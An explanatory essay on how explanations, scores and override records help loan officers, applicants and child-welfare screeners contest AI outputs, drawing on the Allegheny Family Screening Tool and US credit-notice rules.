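# How explanations can help people challenge AI outputs

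## What a person needs in order to disagree with an AI output

AI systems recommend decisions about people in lending, medicine, hiring and welfare. A typical system uses the facts on file about a person to estimate something that nobody can observe at the time, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Some of these estimates are wrong, so organisations usually expect somebody to catch the errors. Researchers in explainable AI have developed methods for showing people why a model produced a given output. One test of such a method is whether it helps a person judge the output and, if the output is wrong, give reasons for disagreeing.

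Two people may be in a position to disagree with an AI output. A reviewer, such as a loan officer looking at a model's recommendation, must accept, change or reject the output before it takes effect. The affected person is the person the decision is about, in this case the loan applicant, who usually hears of the decision afterwards and may seek to have it corrected.

Under the European Union's AI Act, whoever oversees a high-risk system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns this requirement into questions for builders of hiring software, also asks whether overseers can make smaller repairs, such as correcting a parsing error or adjusting a ranking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes changing the inputs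 among the possible interventions, and adds that overseers need the motivation to do the job attentively. But the power to intervene is of little use to overseers who cannot tell a bad output from a good one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer searches for cues that something is wrong, and says those cues must be accessible, observable and timely.

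The affected person has fewer ways to challenge an output. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the applicant's position as adversarial, since she suspects an error and has to find it herself, while the institution may prefer that she doesn't. If a loan officer made the final decision with the model's advice, the applicant also has to work out how the officer used that advice.

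### The terms, applied to one loan

Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the bank's model recommends refusal. The bank's file lists her income as €3,000 a month and her debt payments as €1,900. She actually pays €1,200, because she paid off a car loan in March and nobody updated the file.

| Term | Meaning | In the loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A number or category that states the system's conclusion | The screen shows "risk 87 out of 100: high". |
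| Evidence | Facts about the case, or about the system's reliability, that bear on whether the output is right and that a person can check independently of it | A bank statement shows the final payment on the car loan. |
| Explanation | Anything shown to a person to account for an output, whether or not it contains evidence | The refusal letter cites "insufficient creditworthiness". |
| Feature attribution | An explanation that says how much each input raised or lowered the output | Monthly debt payments added 31 points to the risk score. |
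| Counterfactual explanation | An explanation that names a change in the inputs that would have changed the output | With payments below €1,300 a month, the model would have recommended approval. |
| Progressive disclosure | Showing a short first layer and letting the person open further layers on request | The loan officer sees "debt payments too high" and can open the list of debts, then the record behind each one. |
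| Contestability | The possibility of challenging a decision as mistaken and having it corrected | The applicant proves that she cleared the car loan, and the bank runs the application again. |
| Recourse | Steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, on the assumption that the present one was correct | The bank advises her to pay off a debt and reapply in six months. |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because the applicant wants the loan in both. Recourse is a way for her to become a better risk, assuming the bank judged her correctly. That is bad advice for this applicant because her file is wrong, and she would spend six months fixing a problem she doesn't have.

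Counterfactual explanations can serve either purpose. To produce one, software typically searches for a set of inputs that is as close as possible to the applicant's own but would receive the opposite decision. It can do this without access to the model's inner workings. But many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal. A higher income, a smaller loan or a different age might each have reversed it. Huang and Grote observe that the counterfactuals useful for recourse concern things the applicant can change, whereas a complaint of discrimination depends on things she can't easily change, such as race or gender. If a bank sends every refused applicant one counterfactual, chosen because it is practical to act on, it will rarely send the one that would support a discrimination complaint.

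Feature attributions are computed differently. LIME, a widely used method, generates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the attributions. They approximate how the model behaves for applicants similar to this one, but they don't show whether the €1,900 is correct.

Explanation and evidence therefore need separate names. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation, whether people find it understandable, and whether it helps them do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be readable and persuasive but misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Even a fully accurate account of the computation would not settle the loan officer's question, because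 the model's input can include a debt that no longer exists.

### Five grounds for disagreement

Freiesleben and colleagues write the bank's decision as a rule that is useful for locating mistakes. The bank approves the loan if

p̂(x̃) > τ

where x̃ stands for the facts as the bank has recorded them, p̂ for the model's estimate of the probability that a person with those facts will repay, and τ for the threshold that the bank has chosen. A person can object to the record, to what the record omits, to the estimate or to the rule itself, and each objection calls for different information.

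**An input is wrong.** Employment status changes, credit histories contain duplicate entries, and a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the applicant often cannot see such errors because she knows only the details she entered herself. She and the loan officer need to see the recorded values and, in practice, when and where each one was obtained. They also need a way to check whether the corrected value would change the result, such as rerunning the model.

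A counterfactual may expose the error by luck. In the example above, it does because the applicant can compare €1,300 with what she actually pays. A counterfactual about her length of employment would not have revealed the error. Huang and Grote discuss a similar mortgage refusal and sensibly recommend showing people the record and asking them to confirm it.

**A relevant fact is missing.** Every value in a loan applicant's file may be correct while the file omits something that matters, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Similarly, a student accused of cheating may have drafts and a version history that the detection software didn't analyze. The person objecting needs a list of the information the system used and a way to submit what is missing. The reviewer needs the list too, because a loan officer who learns about the new job can't tell whether to adjust the recommendation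 without knowing whether the model already included it.

**The system is unreliable for this kind of case.** A model can perform well for applicants overall but badly for a subset, such as self-employed people whose income varies from month to month. An overall accuracy figure would not show this, so the reviewer needs error rates for comparable cases, or at least some indication of how many such cases the developers trained and tested the model on. Huang and Grote argue that ordinary people cannot reasonably assess a model's reliability themselves, because doing so takes statistical and technical expertise. Experts have to do it and publish the results, for example in a model card, a short document describing how a model performs and what choices went into it.

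Sometimes an AI output rests on correct facts, but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a man named Yaojun, with the counterfactual explanation that he would not have been high-risk if he were not vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and iron deficiency causes fatigue, so the inference is reasonable in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and patients with this condition tend to have too much iron. If he knows a fair amount about iron, seeing that the prediction depends on his diet allows him to explain why it fails for him.

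A written rationale for a loan decision, which a language model usually generates, might say that "two job changes in three years indicate unstable income". If each move came with a raise, the facts are true but the conclusion is poor. To object, the reviewer must see which facts the conclusion was based on and how they were supposed to support it. The time this checking takes is a separate problem, and a serious one for long rationales. Feature attributions help less. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, an applicant may notice that asking for a larger loan raised her chances of approval. That looks wrong, but it shows at most that the model errs somewhere near her case, and a formal account of contestability has to separate such hints from grounds for reversing a decision.

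**The standard is wrong.** The bank may have set its threshold too cautiously, or trained its model to predict something other than what the bank cares about. A model that predicts any late payment within a year does not predict whether a borrower will eventually default. Huang and Grote cite a well-known medical example, in which developers used the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their health needs.

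A decision can also depend on a factor that should not count. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skill service jobs after taking personality tests. To object, he had to know that his test results were the reason, and then argue that they reflected his condition and had too little to do with the work. People who want to challenge the standard behind a decision therefore need to see what the system predicts, which factors it uses and where the cut-off is. A loan officer can seldom change the bank's policy, but she can notice when a score measures something other than what she has to decide.

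### A score offered as its own reason

Now suppose the loan officer's screen reads "high risk, because the risk score is 87". If the bank labels every score above 80 as high, this explanation only repeats the labelling rule. It doesn't give the debt figure, so she cannot find the stale car loan. It also leaves out what the model considered, how the model performs for applicants like this one, which fact led to the conclusion, and what "risk" refers to. The explanation therefore doesn't help her disagree on any of the five grounds.

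The argument generalises. Let s be the score and e an explanation that depends on nothing except s. Then

P(output is right | s, e) = P(output is right | s)

because anyone who knows the score could have written the explanation. A mistaken 87 and a sound 87 produce the same sentence. Longer wording makes no difference: "the applicant's profile indicates an elevated likelihood of default" has more syllables and the same content.

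A score can still be informative without an explanation. An 81 is closer to the cut-off than an 87, so a loan officer with limited time might sensibly check the 81s first. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) makes a related point about confidence percentages, which don't explain why a model made a prediction but can help people decide whether to rely on it. If the bank adds that 40% of past borrowers with scores between 85 and 90 defaulted, the loan officer has evidence about reliability. But that track record is identical for every applicant in the band, so it gives her a reason to be careful with 87s in general but no way to identify which of them are wrong.

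Showing people more scores can also lead them to follow wrong advice more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the system's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time whether those two conclusions agreed or conflicted, so agreement gave no information about accuracy. Participants who saw agreement still followed the advice more often, whether or not it was correct, and seeing a conflict did not change participants' decisions.

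In an ordinary system, a conflict between components may well signal a problem, and displaying it would then give the reviewer evidence. But the reviewer would need to know what a conflict implies, which Mishra and colleagues recommend that designers explain. The same caution applies to progressive disclosure, which reveals detail in layers and which the recruitment guidance mentions as a possible measure against excessive reliance on AI. If the layer beneath "high risk" shows three sub-scores but not the applicant's debts, opening it gives the loan officer nothing to check.

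### Telling good review from bad

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. The same reviewer can make both errors, so measuring only one gives a misleading picture of how well they judge AI outputs.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Because each question has only two possible answers, a reviewer who overrides the AI either corrects one of its 20 errors or turns one of its 80 correct answers into a mistake. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each go through all 100 cases.

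| Reviewer | Errors overridden (of 20) | Correct outputs overridden (of 80) | Outputs accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Ben | 15 | 10 | 75 | 85 |
| Chloe | 10 | 20 | 70 | 70 |

The last column equals 80, plus the errors overridden, minus the correct outputs overridden. Ana accepts everything, so she lets all 20 errors through and gets the same result as the AI alone. Ben accepts five errors and overrides ten correct outputs, but he does better than the AI. A third of Chloe's overrides hit an error, compared with a fifth if she overrode at random, so she has some ability to spot mistakes. She still makes the results worse, because an override in this setting improves them on average only if it is more likely than not to be right.

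A manager would learn little from agreement rates alone about how well reviewers catch AI errors. Ben accepts 75% of outputs and Chloe 70%, but their accuracy could differ by much more. If 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, a reviewer who accepts 75 could in principle finish with anywhere from 55 right, by overriding 25 correct outputs, to 95 right, by overriding all 20 errors and only five correct outputs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its method on separating how often someone follows the AI from how well they tell one case from another.

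Final accuracy is a better measure than agreement, but it can also hide changes in how people respond to advice. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), participants overrode 35.1% of incorrect recommendations and followed 81.6% of correct ones. When the recommendations came with predicted outcomes, people overrode fewer of the incorrect ones (29.1%) and followed more of the correct ones (83.8%). The two shifts roughly cancelled, and accuracy stayed between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three conditions, so anyone looking only at accuracy would have missed that the predicted outcomes made people more likely to follow the AI.

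Ben may also be less typical than he seems. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with an AI performed worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Asking reviewers whether they trust a system cannot replace counting what they do with its outputs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies of reliance on AI, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. One person may express great trust in a system because it tends to agree with her, without ever assessing its advice, while another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found that the features of explanations that people trusted differed from those that predicted a correct answer. People's reports of how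 well they understand a system are also unreliable. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025), a dissertation whose experiments include a loan-approval task, found that explanations can lead people to overestimate their understanding, which can itself lead to overreliance.

Experiments differ in whether they count it as overreliance when a reviewer accepts a wrong AI output but would have made the same mistake unaided. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed count such cases, as the definition above does. Another ten use a newer scheme that excludes them, on the grounds that the AI did not change the reviewer's mind. Overreliance rates from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable.

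The newer scheme requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies did. Researchers can arrange this, and they know the correct answers in advance. A bank is in a worse position because its loan officers may see the score before they have formed their own view, and nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

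## Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County: a score without reasons

Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a risk score to help its staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect. The staff see the score but no explanation of how it was produced. For the first 17 months, a software fault also made some of the scores wrong. Researchers later calculated the correct scores to check whether staff had followed the wrong ones.

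### From the phone call to the decision

Screening begins when someone, perhaps a teacher or a relative, calls the county's hotline about a child. A call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family in the county's databases and writes a report, called a referral. The screener then recommends either screening the referral in, which means a caseworker will investigate the family, or screening it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires an investigation for some allegations, including bodily injury and sexual abuse, so the score can affect only the remaining, discretionary referrals.

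The databases hold hundreds of items about the people named in a referral, and screeners struggle to use them systematically. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses them into a score from 1 to 20. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, describe how the first version worked. It used demographic data, criminal history, behavioural health records, past contact with child welfare and use of public assistance. One model predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years of being screened in. A second predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years of being screened out. Staff saw only the highest result:

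S = max(p₁, r₁, p₂, r₂, …)

where p₁ is the first child's foster-care score, r₁ is the same child's re-referral score, and so on for every child in the referral. Suppose one child scores 15 for foster care and 1 for re-referral, while a sibling scores 3 and 10. The screen shows 15. The screener can't tell which child that number belongs to, or whether it predicts a removal or just another phone call.

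The display groups scores into low (1–9), medium (10–14) and high (15–20). If any child's foster-care score is 18 or above, staff see a "mandatory screen-in" message instead. Despite the name, a supervisor can still screen the referral out after documenting a reason.

Screeners often have information that the tool lacks. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37 hours of observations and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. In one case that staff described, the score seemed high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff screened the referral in because the caller had made worrying allegations about a relative who was visiting the child, and the tool had no information about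 the visit. Since 2018 the tool has used broad categories of allegation, such as "Caregiver Substance Abuse", but it can't use the details of what the caller said.

It is less clear whether screeners decide before they see the score. Cheng and colleagues say screeners make a recommendation first and run the tool afterwards, whereas Kawakami and colleagues describe the score as one of the factors in the recommendation. Kawakami and colleagues also watched a screener change a recommendation from screen-out to screen-in after seeing a high score that was below the mandatory level, although the screener had told them that the score had never had this effect.

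### The tool in 2026

The county still uses the tool. The current Department of Human Services (DHS) web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it in the present tense and lists no recent changes to the model. The main documented revision came in late 2018, when a second version dropped public-assistance records and the re-referral model. DHS's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) explains that high re-referral scores could reflect outcomes other than serious abuse and neglect.

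The county's account of what the score means has also changed. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) says the tool predicts a later foster care placement. An older version of the *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page refers to long-term involvement in child welfare, and the current version refers to the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". These are different events, since a child can be harmed without anyone reporting it, and the county can remove a child who would have been safe at home. If the model still predicts foster care, the newest description is the least accurate of the three, and a screener who relied on it would misread the score.

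### Seventeen months of wrong scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the faulty scores. The software that fetched the model's inputs sometimes returned zeros for counts and yes-or-no items, so a family's history could be in the county's database but missing from the calculation. Most of the displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones. The paper doesn't say who discovered the fault, but it suggests that workers might have noticed it if the screen had listed the inputs, which implies that they didn't notice it.

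The researchers recalculated the scores from stored records and compared them with the scores staff had seen between August 2016 and December 2017. Some differed because information about a case had changed over time.

| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| All those displayed as mandatory | 66% |
| Those displayed as mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11–15, correct score higher | almost 60% |
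| Displayed score 11–15, all others | around 30% |

Staff were therefore more likely to reject a mandatory label when it was mistaken. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the figure for correct ones must be somewhat higher and the real gap wider than nine points. Staff still followed most of the mistaken labels.

Staff did much better when the displayed score was too low. In the 11–15 range, they screened in underestimated referrals about twice as often as other referrals. Investigators later agreed with many of these decisions. More than half of the underestimated referrals that staff screened in led to county services, compared with 15% of the others. When the displayed score was too high, the researchers saw a clear effect only in the top band.

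A score is "wrong" here if it differs from what the model should have produced. A family with a mistaken mandatory label may still have needed a visit, so the 57% is not a rate of overreliance.

Staff who never looked at the score would also have produced much of this pattern, since they would have decided from the same records that the correct score summarises. The best evidence that staff did use the tool is that their decisions changed when it launched. Among referrals that the model, working correctly, would have labelled mandatory, the screen-in rate rose from 58% to 71%, starting in the month of the launch, while the overall rate stayed around 45%. This before-and-after comparison had no random assignment, but the researchers found no other change in policy or in the types of calls that would account for the increase.

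De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons why staff could catch errors, although the data can't confirm them. Staff could still consult the call and the original records, including the history that the faulty software had turned into zeros. They had also learned the job before there was a score. Fewer staff will have that experience as people leave, and only four of the nine screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed said they had ever worked in their position without the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than senior workers' did. The 2016–17 results may therefore no longer hold, although this finding doesn't prove that newer staff decide worse.

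### Disagreement and the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the county had automatically investigated every discretionary referral with a score of 15 or more, which it has never done. They reported that automation would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children, compared with 9 points for the decisions staff actually made. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recalculated all the results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

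| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The claim that workers "reduced" disparities is based on the bottom two rows. It is more precise to say that workers disagreed with the score in ways that kept the gap about where it was before the tool.

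The automatic policy would also have led to investigations for about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% under the workers' decisions. This makes it slightly unfair to compare the percentage-point gaps between the two groups, but the ratio of their rates was also lower under the workers, at 1.16 compared with 1.36 under the score alone.

Workers could reduce racial disparities without aiming at racial balance. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a co-author's summary of the research, describes a worker who looked at criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents were abusing drugs. The worker gave no weight to a prison term from ten years earlier.

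Other studies, which compare workers who have a score with workers who don't, are more favourable to the tools. Rittenhouse (2026) finds that introducing the Allegheny tool reduced Black-white disparities in both screening and removals from home. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a risk score in child protection, finds smaller racial disparities among low-scoring children when workers could see the score. These results are consistent with those of Cheng and colleagues, because workers and the score can each correct some of the other's errors.

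Nobody has shown that the workers' decisions were more accurate overall than the score alone. In the original analysis, the score alone was accurate for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the score was accurate for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure is also weak because the decision can affect the outcome used to grade it. A screen-in counts as correct if the child later enters foster care or somebody reports the child again, and an investigation can make foster care more likely.

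### Guessing at the causes

Staff could sensibly disagree with the score without an explanation because they had their own evidence from the call and the records, such as the fact that a father was in jail. An explanation would have helped them decide how much to adjust for his absence, which is a reason to discount the score only if the tool included him in its calculation.

The county gave workers little information about the model because its designers worried that workers would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. The workers tried to figure out for themselves how the model behaved. Screeners bet with each other on what a score would be, and some staff ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see how the score changed.

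Kawakami and colleagues compared the resulting theories with the model's documentation. Workers correctly believed that repeated referrals and younger children raised scores. They were wrong, or only partly right, on several other points:

- One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then reran a case after adding new ones and watched the score go up.
- Workers thought that more people in a referral meant a higher score. This is true of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but the number of children has a negative weight.
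- A supervisor named public assistance as one of the things driving high scores, although the tool had stopped using those records in 2018.

The mistake about public assistance matters most when staff disagree with a score. A supervisor who discounts a high score because they think the tool penalises families on welfare is relying on a reason that no longer applies, and may miss what raised the score. The belief about family size is more understandable because, at least in the first version, staff saw the highest score among the children, so adding a child could raise the displayed score even though family size had a negative weight.

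Workers sometimes could not explain a score at all. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 on a rerun with no apparent change to the inputs, and experiences like this led some workers to regard the tool as unreliable. Keeping the tool's workings secret also did not fully prevent manipulation. One worker who believed that allegation categories affected the score was reluctant to "go super crazy" when entering them, in case they raised it unfairly.

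Workers generally ignored scores in the middle range, which gave them neither a clear recommendation nor anything to investigate. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found the same in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. Caseworkers there paid attention to very high and very low scores but seldom changed their decisions to match. When they disagreed, they said that the algorithm overemphasized history and lacked context. This criticism is fair, but it applies to every score, including the correct ones. "The father is in jail" is a better objection because somebody can check it and it applies only to one case.

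### What an override leaves behind

An Allegheny supervisor who wants to screen out a referral with a mandatory label must write an explanation in a free-text box. The designers hoped this would make people reflect before overriding the label and produce feedback about possible errors. Cheng and colleagues found that supervisors screened out 21.0% of children with the label. The rate calculated from De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures is 34%, but those figures use the labels that staff actually saw, while Cheng and colleagues used corrected scores and a longer period.

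The staff Kawakami and colleagues interviewed saw little point in writing these explanations. They often got no reply, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some gave up. They also knew that an analytics team held monthly meetings about how often they overrode mandatory labels, and several felt pressure not to override them "too often". Some said they occasionally agreed with the score against their own judgement. If staff respond to this monitoring by agreeing more often, managers will see fewer of the disagreements that could reveal a fault in the score.

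Another gap in the override process is that it requires an explanation only when a supervisor screens out a referral with a mandatory label. Screening in a family with a score of 4 requires none. But staff best handled the faulty scores that were too low, so the process would have collected little of what they knew about the fault.

A more useful record would include a specific claim about the case, in either direction, and a way to check it. Four situations that workers described to Kawakami and colleagues show how much these claims can vary.

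| What the worker knows | What to record | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| The father counted in the score is in jail and has no contact with the child | Which person should not count, and how the worker confirmed it | The supervisor can approve the override. The maintainers can check how the tool selects people. |
| Parents in a custody dispute keep reporting each other | Which earlier reports look like retaliation, and why | The maintainers can test whether such reports predict anything. |
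| The score is low, but a relative who may be dangerous is visiting the child | Who the relative is, and what the caller alleged | The supervisor can screen the referral in. |
| The score is high, but the only complaint is that a teenager is skipping school | That the score may be right but doesn't bear on the allegation | Managers can reconsider whether the mandatory label should apply to truancy reports. |

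In the truancy case, the model may have made no mistake, because workers screen for immediate danger while the tool predicts events over two years. Recording the case as a model error would send the maintainers looking for a fault that isn't there. A single free-text box mixes such cases with real errors, so someone has to read every entry to separate them. If workers instead chose from a short list of reasons and added a sentence of detail, the maintainers could count complaints by type. For example, twenty reports of missing family history in one month would suggest a broken database query.

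The record should also preserve the inputs exactly as the tool received them. De-Arteaga and colleagues could recalculate the correct scores but could not reproduce the fault, so they couldn't work out what staff would have seen for earlier referrals. The record should include what happened to the child afterwards, and note that screened-out families are not investigated. If nobody reports the child again, the override may have been right, or nobody may have noticed the harm.

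Workers can only report a wrong input if they can see it, and the Allegheny screen didn't show the inputs. Several interviewees wanted to know the main factors behind a score, or to remove an item and see what changed. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether this kind of display would have helped during the fault. It might have exposed the false zeros, but workers might also have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records, which had let them catch the errors.

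## Credit refusals in American and European law

Allegheny County's call screeners could challenge a risk score because they had heard the call and could open the family's records. A refused loan applicant knows her own finances, but she knows only as much about the lender's file and model as the lender tells her. American law requires the lender to name the main factors behind the refusal. EU law lets the applicant see the data the lender holds about her and, if the decision was automated, get an explanation of how the lender used it.

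### Why a failed score is not a reason

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders in the United States from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex or age. In 1976 Congress amended it to require lenders to explain refusals. The Senate report on the amendment, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, predicted that lenders who had to explain their decisions would discriminate less, and that applicants would learn where their credit fell short. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the detailed rules, noted another purpose in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). If a lender had acted on wrong or inadequate information, the applicant could use the reasons to get the mistake corrected. Congress therefore wanted the notice to support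 both recourse and contestability.

The duty is in section 1002.9 of Regulation B, which implements the Act. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell her that she can get them by asking within 60 days. The duty is the same whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. Some requirements are looser for business credit and small lenders. For example, a company with annual revenue above $1 million has to ask for the reasons in writing, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give them orally.

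A lender's reasons for refusing credit must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies, or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, which would only restate the refusal.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, covers decisions that rely on a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries). This disclosure doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because the factors that lowered the score may differ from the lender's reasons for refusing the loan. Saying that the lender consulted a credit report isn't enough either. If the lender refused the loan because the report showed missed payments, it has to say so.

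In ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), a bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as its reason for refusing a mortgage to a non-permanent resident. The applicant had a strong credit score and enough income, but the bank could not tell whether the income would continue. The journal, a trade magazine for American bankers, advised against that wording and suggested "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". The exact reason matters because it helps the applicant choose what evidence to send. If he reads that his income is insufficient, he will probably send payslips, even though the bank already accepts that he earns enough. If he knows that the bank doubts whether his income will continue, he can send a long-term employment contract or proof that he may keep working in the country.

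### Choosing reasons from a scorecard

With a scorecard, a lender gives points for several facts about an applicant and compares the total with a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 200. An applicant gets 30 points for her credit history, 40 for how she uses her credit cards, 65 for income and 50 for how long she has lived at her address. Her total is 185, so the lender refuses the loan.

It isn't obvious which of the four numbers led to the refusal. Credit history is the lowest, but a factor worth at most 30 points would look low for everybody, so the lender needs to compare her with other applicants. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which gives the official interpretations of the rule, accepts two comparisons. The lender can identify the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. It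 can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

Suppose this lender uses the first method:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 30 | 50 | −20 |
| Card use | 40 | 55 | −15 |
| Income | 65 | 55 | +10 |
| Length of residence | 50 | 42 | +8 |
| Total | 185 | 202 | −17 |

The lender ranks the factors by

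shortfall = aⱼ − sⱼ

where sⱼ is the applicant's points for factor j and aⱼ is the comparison average. She has two shortfalls, 20 points for credit history and 15 for card use, and these are the reasons she gets. On income and residence she did better than people to whom the lender gave loans.

The second method can produce a different notice for the same application. If the averages among all applicants are 45, 58, 70 and 48, her shortfalls are 15 points for credit history, 18 for card use and 5 for income, while residence is still above average. Card use is now the main reason, and the lender might add income as a third. Both notices would be lawful. Regulation B doesn't require the lender to tell her which group it compared her with, so she can't know that her income was slightly low by only one of the two standards.

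The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant. It doesn't explain the figure, but presumably the worry is that a long list hides the reasons that mattered most. In this example, four reasons would cover the entire scorecard, including two factors on which the applicant did well. A short list makes sense for somebody who wants to know what to improve, although a person looking for an error might prefer a longer one.

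A lender also doesn't have to say how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must name the true factor even if the connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as in the CFPB's example of "age of automobile". Consumer Compliance Outlook points out that not having to explain a factor may help lenders that use machine-learning models with known variables whose relevance is hard for a consumer to see.

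This flexibility puts the applicant at a disadvantage. The 1976 Senate report's examples of useful reasons were a short residence in the area, a recent change of employment and an already over-extended financial situation. The applicant can learn from any of these what was wrong. But "card use" might mean either that she has used too much of her credit limit or that she uses her cards too little for the lender to judge her. She could easily guess wrong and spend months making her score worse.

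### What the two reasons let her dispute

Given "credit history" and "card use" as the reasons, the applicant orders her credit report and finds a missed payment that belongs to someone with a similar name. She now has a specific objection that the lender can check. If she had been told only that she fell short of 200, she would not have known where to look.

But she can't tell whether correcting the report would get her the loan, because Regulation B doesn't require the lender to disclose her points for each factor or the pass mark. She is 15 points short of the pass mark. If removing the missed payment raises her credit history from 30 points to 48, her total becomes 203 and she passes. If her credit history rises only to 40, her total is 195, and the lender would have refused her even with an accurate record.

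The method can also hide an error whose correction would reverse the decision. Suppose the lender's file says she has lived at her address for four years, but she has lived there for twelve, which is worth 65 points instead of 50. The correction would bring her total to exactly 200. But length of residence isn't on the notice, because her 50 points were already above the average of 42. The lender has followed the rule and sent her to check two entries that may both be correct. The rule selects factors on which an applicant compares badly with others, and the errors may be in other factors.

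Applicants find it even harder to raise facts that are missing from their applications. If an application lacks information that the lender normally requires, the lender can ask for it in writing and give the applicant a reasonable time to send it. This doesn't help with a fact that the lender never asks about, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. An applicant who is given "income" as a reason for refusal may guess that such a contract would matter, but this applicant did well on income, so she has no cue to mention it.

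The notice doesn't include the scorecard's error rate for people like her. She may learn that the lender uses a factor she considers irrelevant, but not how much weight it has. In October 2020, some participants at a CFPB event on improving these notices proposed telling applicants how to raise their chances next time, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook. That is advice for recourse, so it wouldn't help the woman with the wrong address history.

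Lenders must keep the records of a consumer's application for 25 months after telling her the decision, so she has time to investigate, and the evidence should still exist if she complains.

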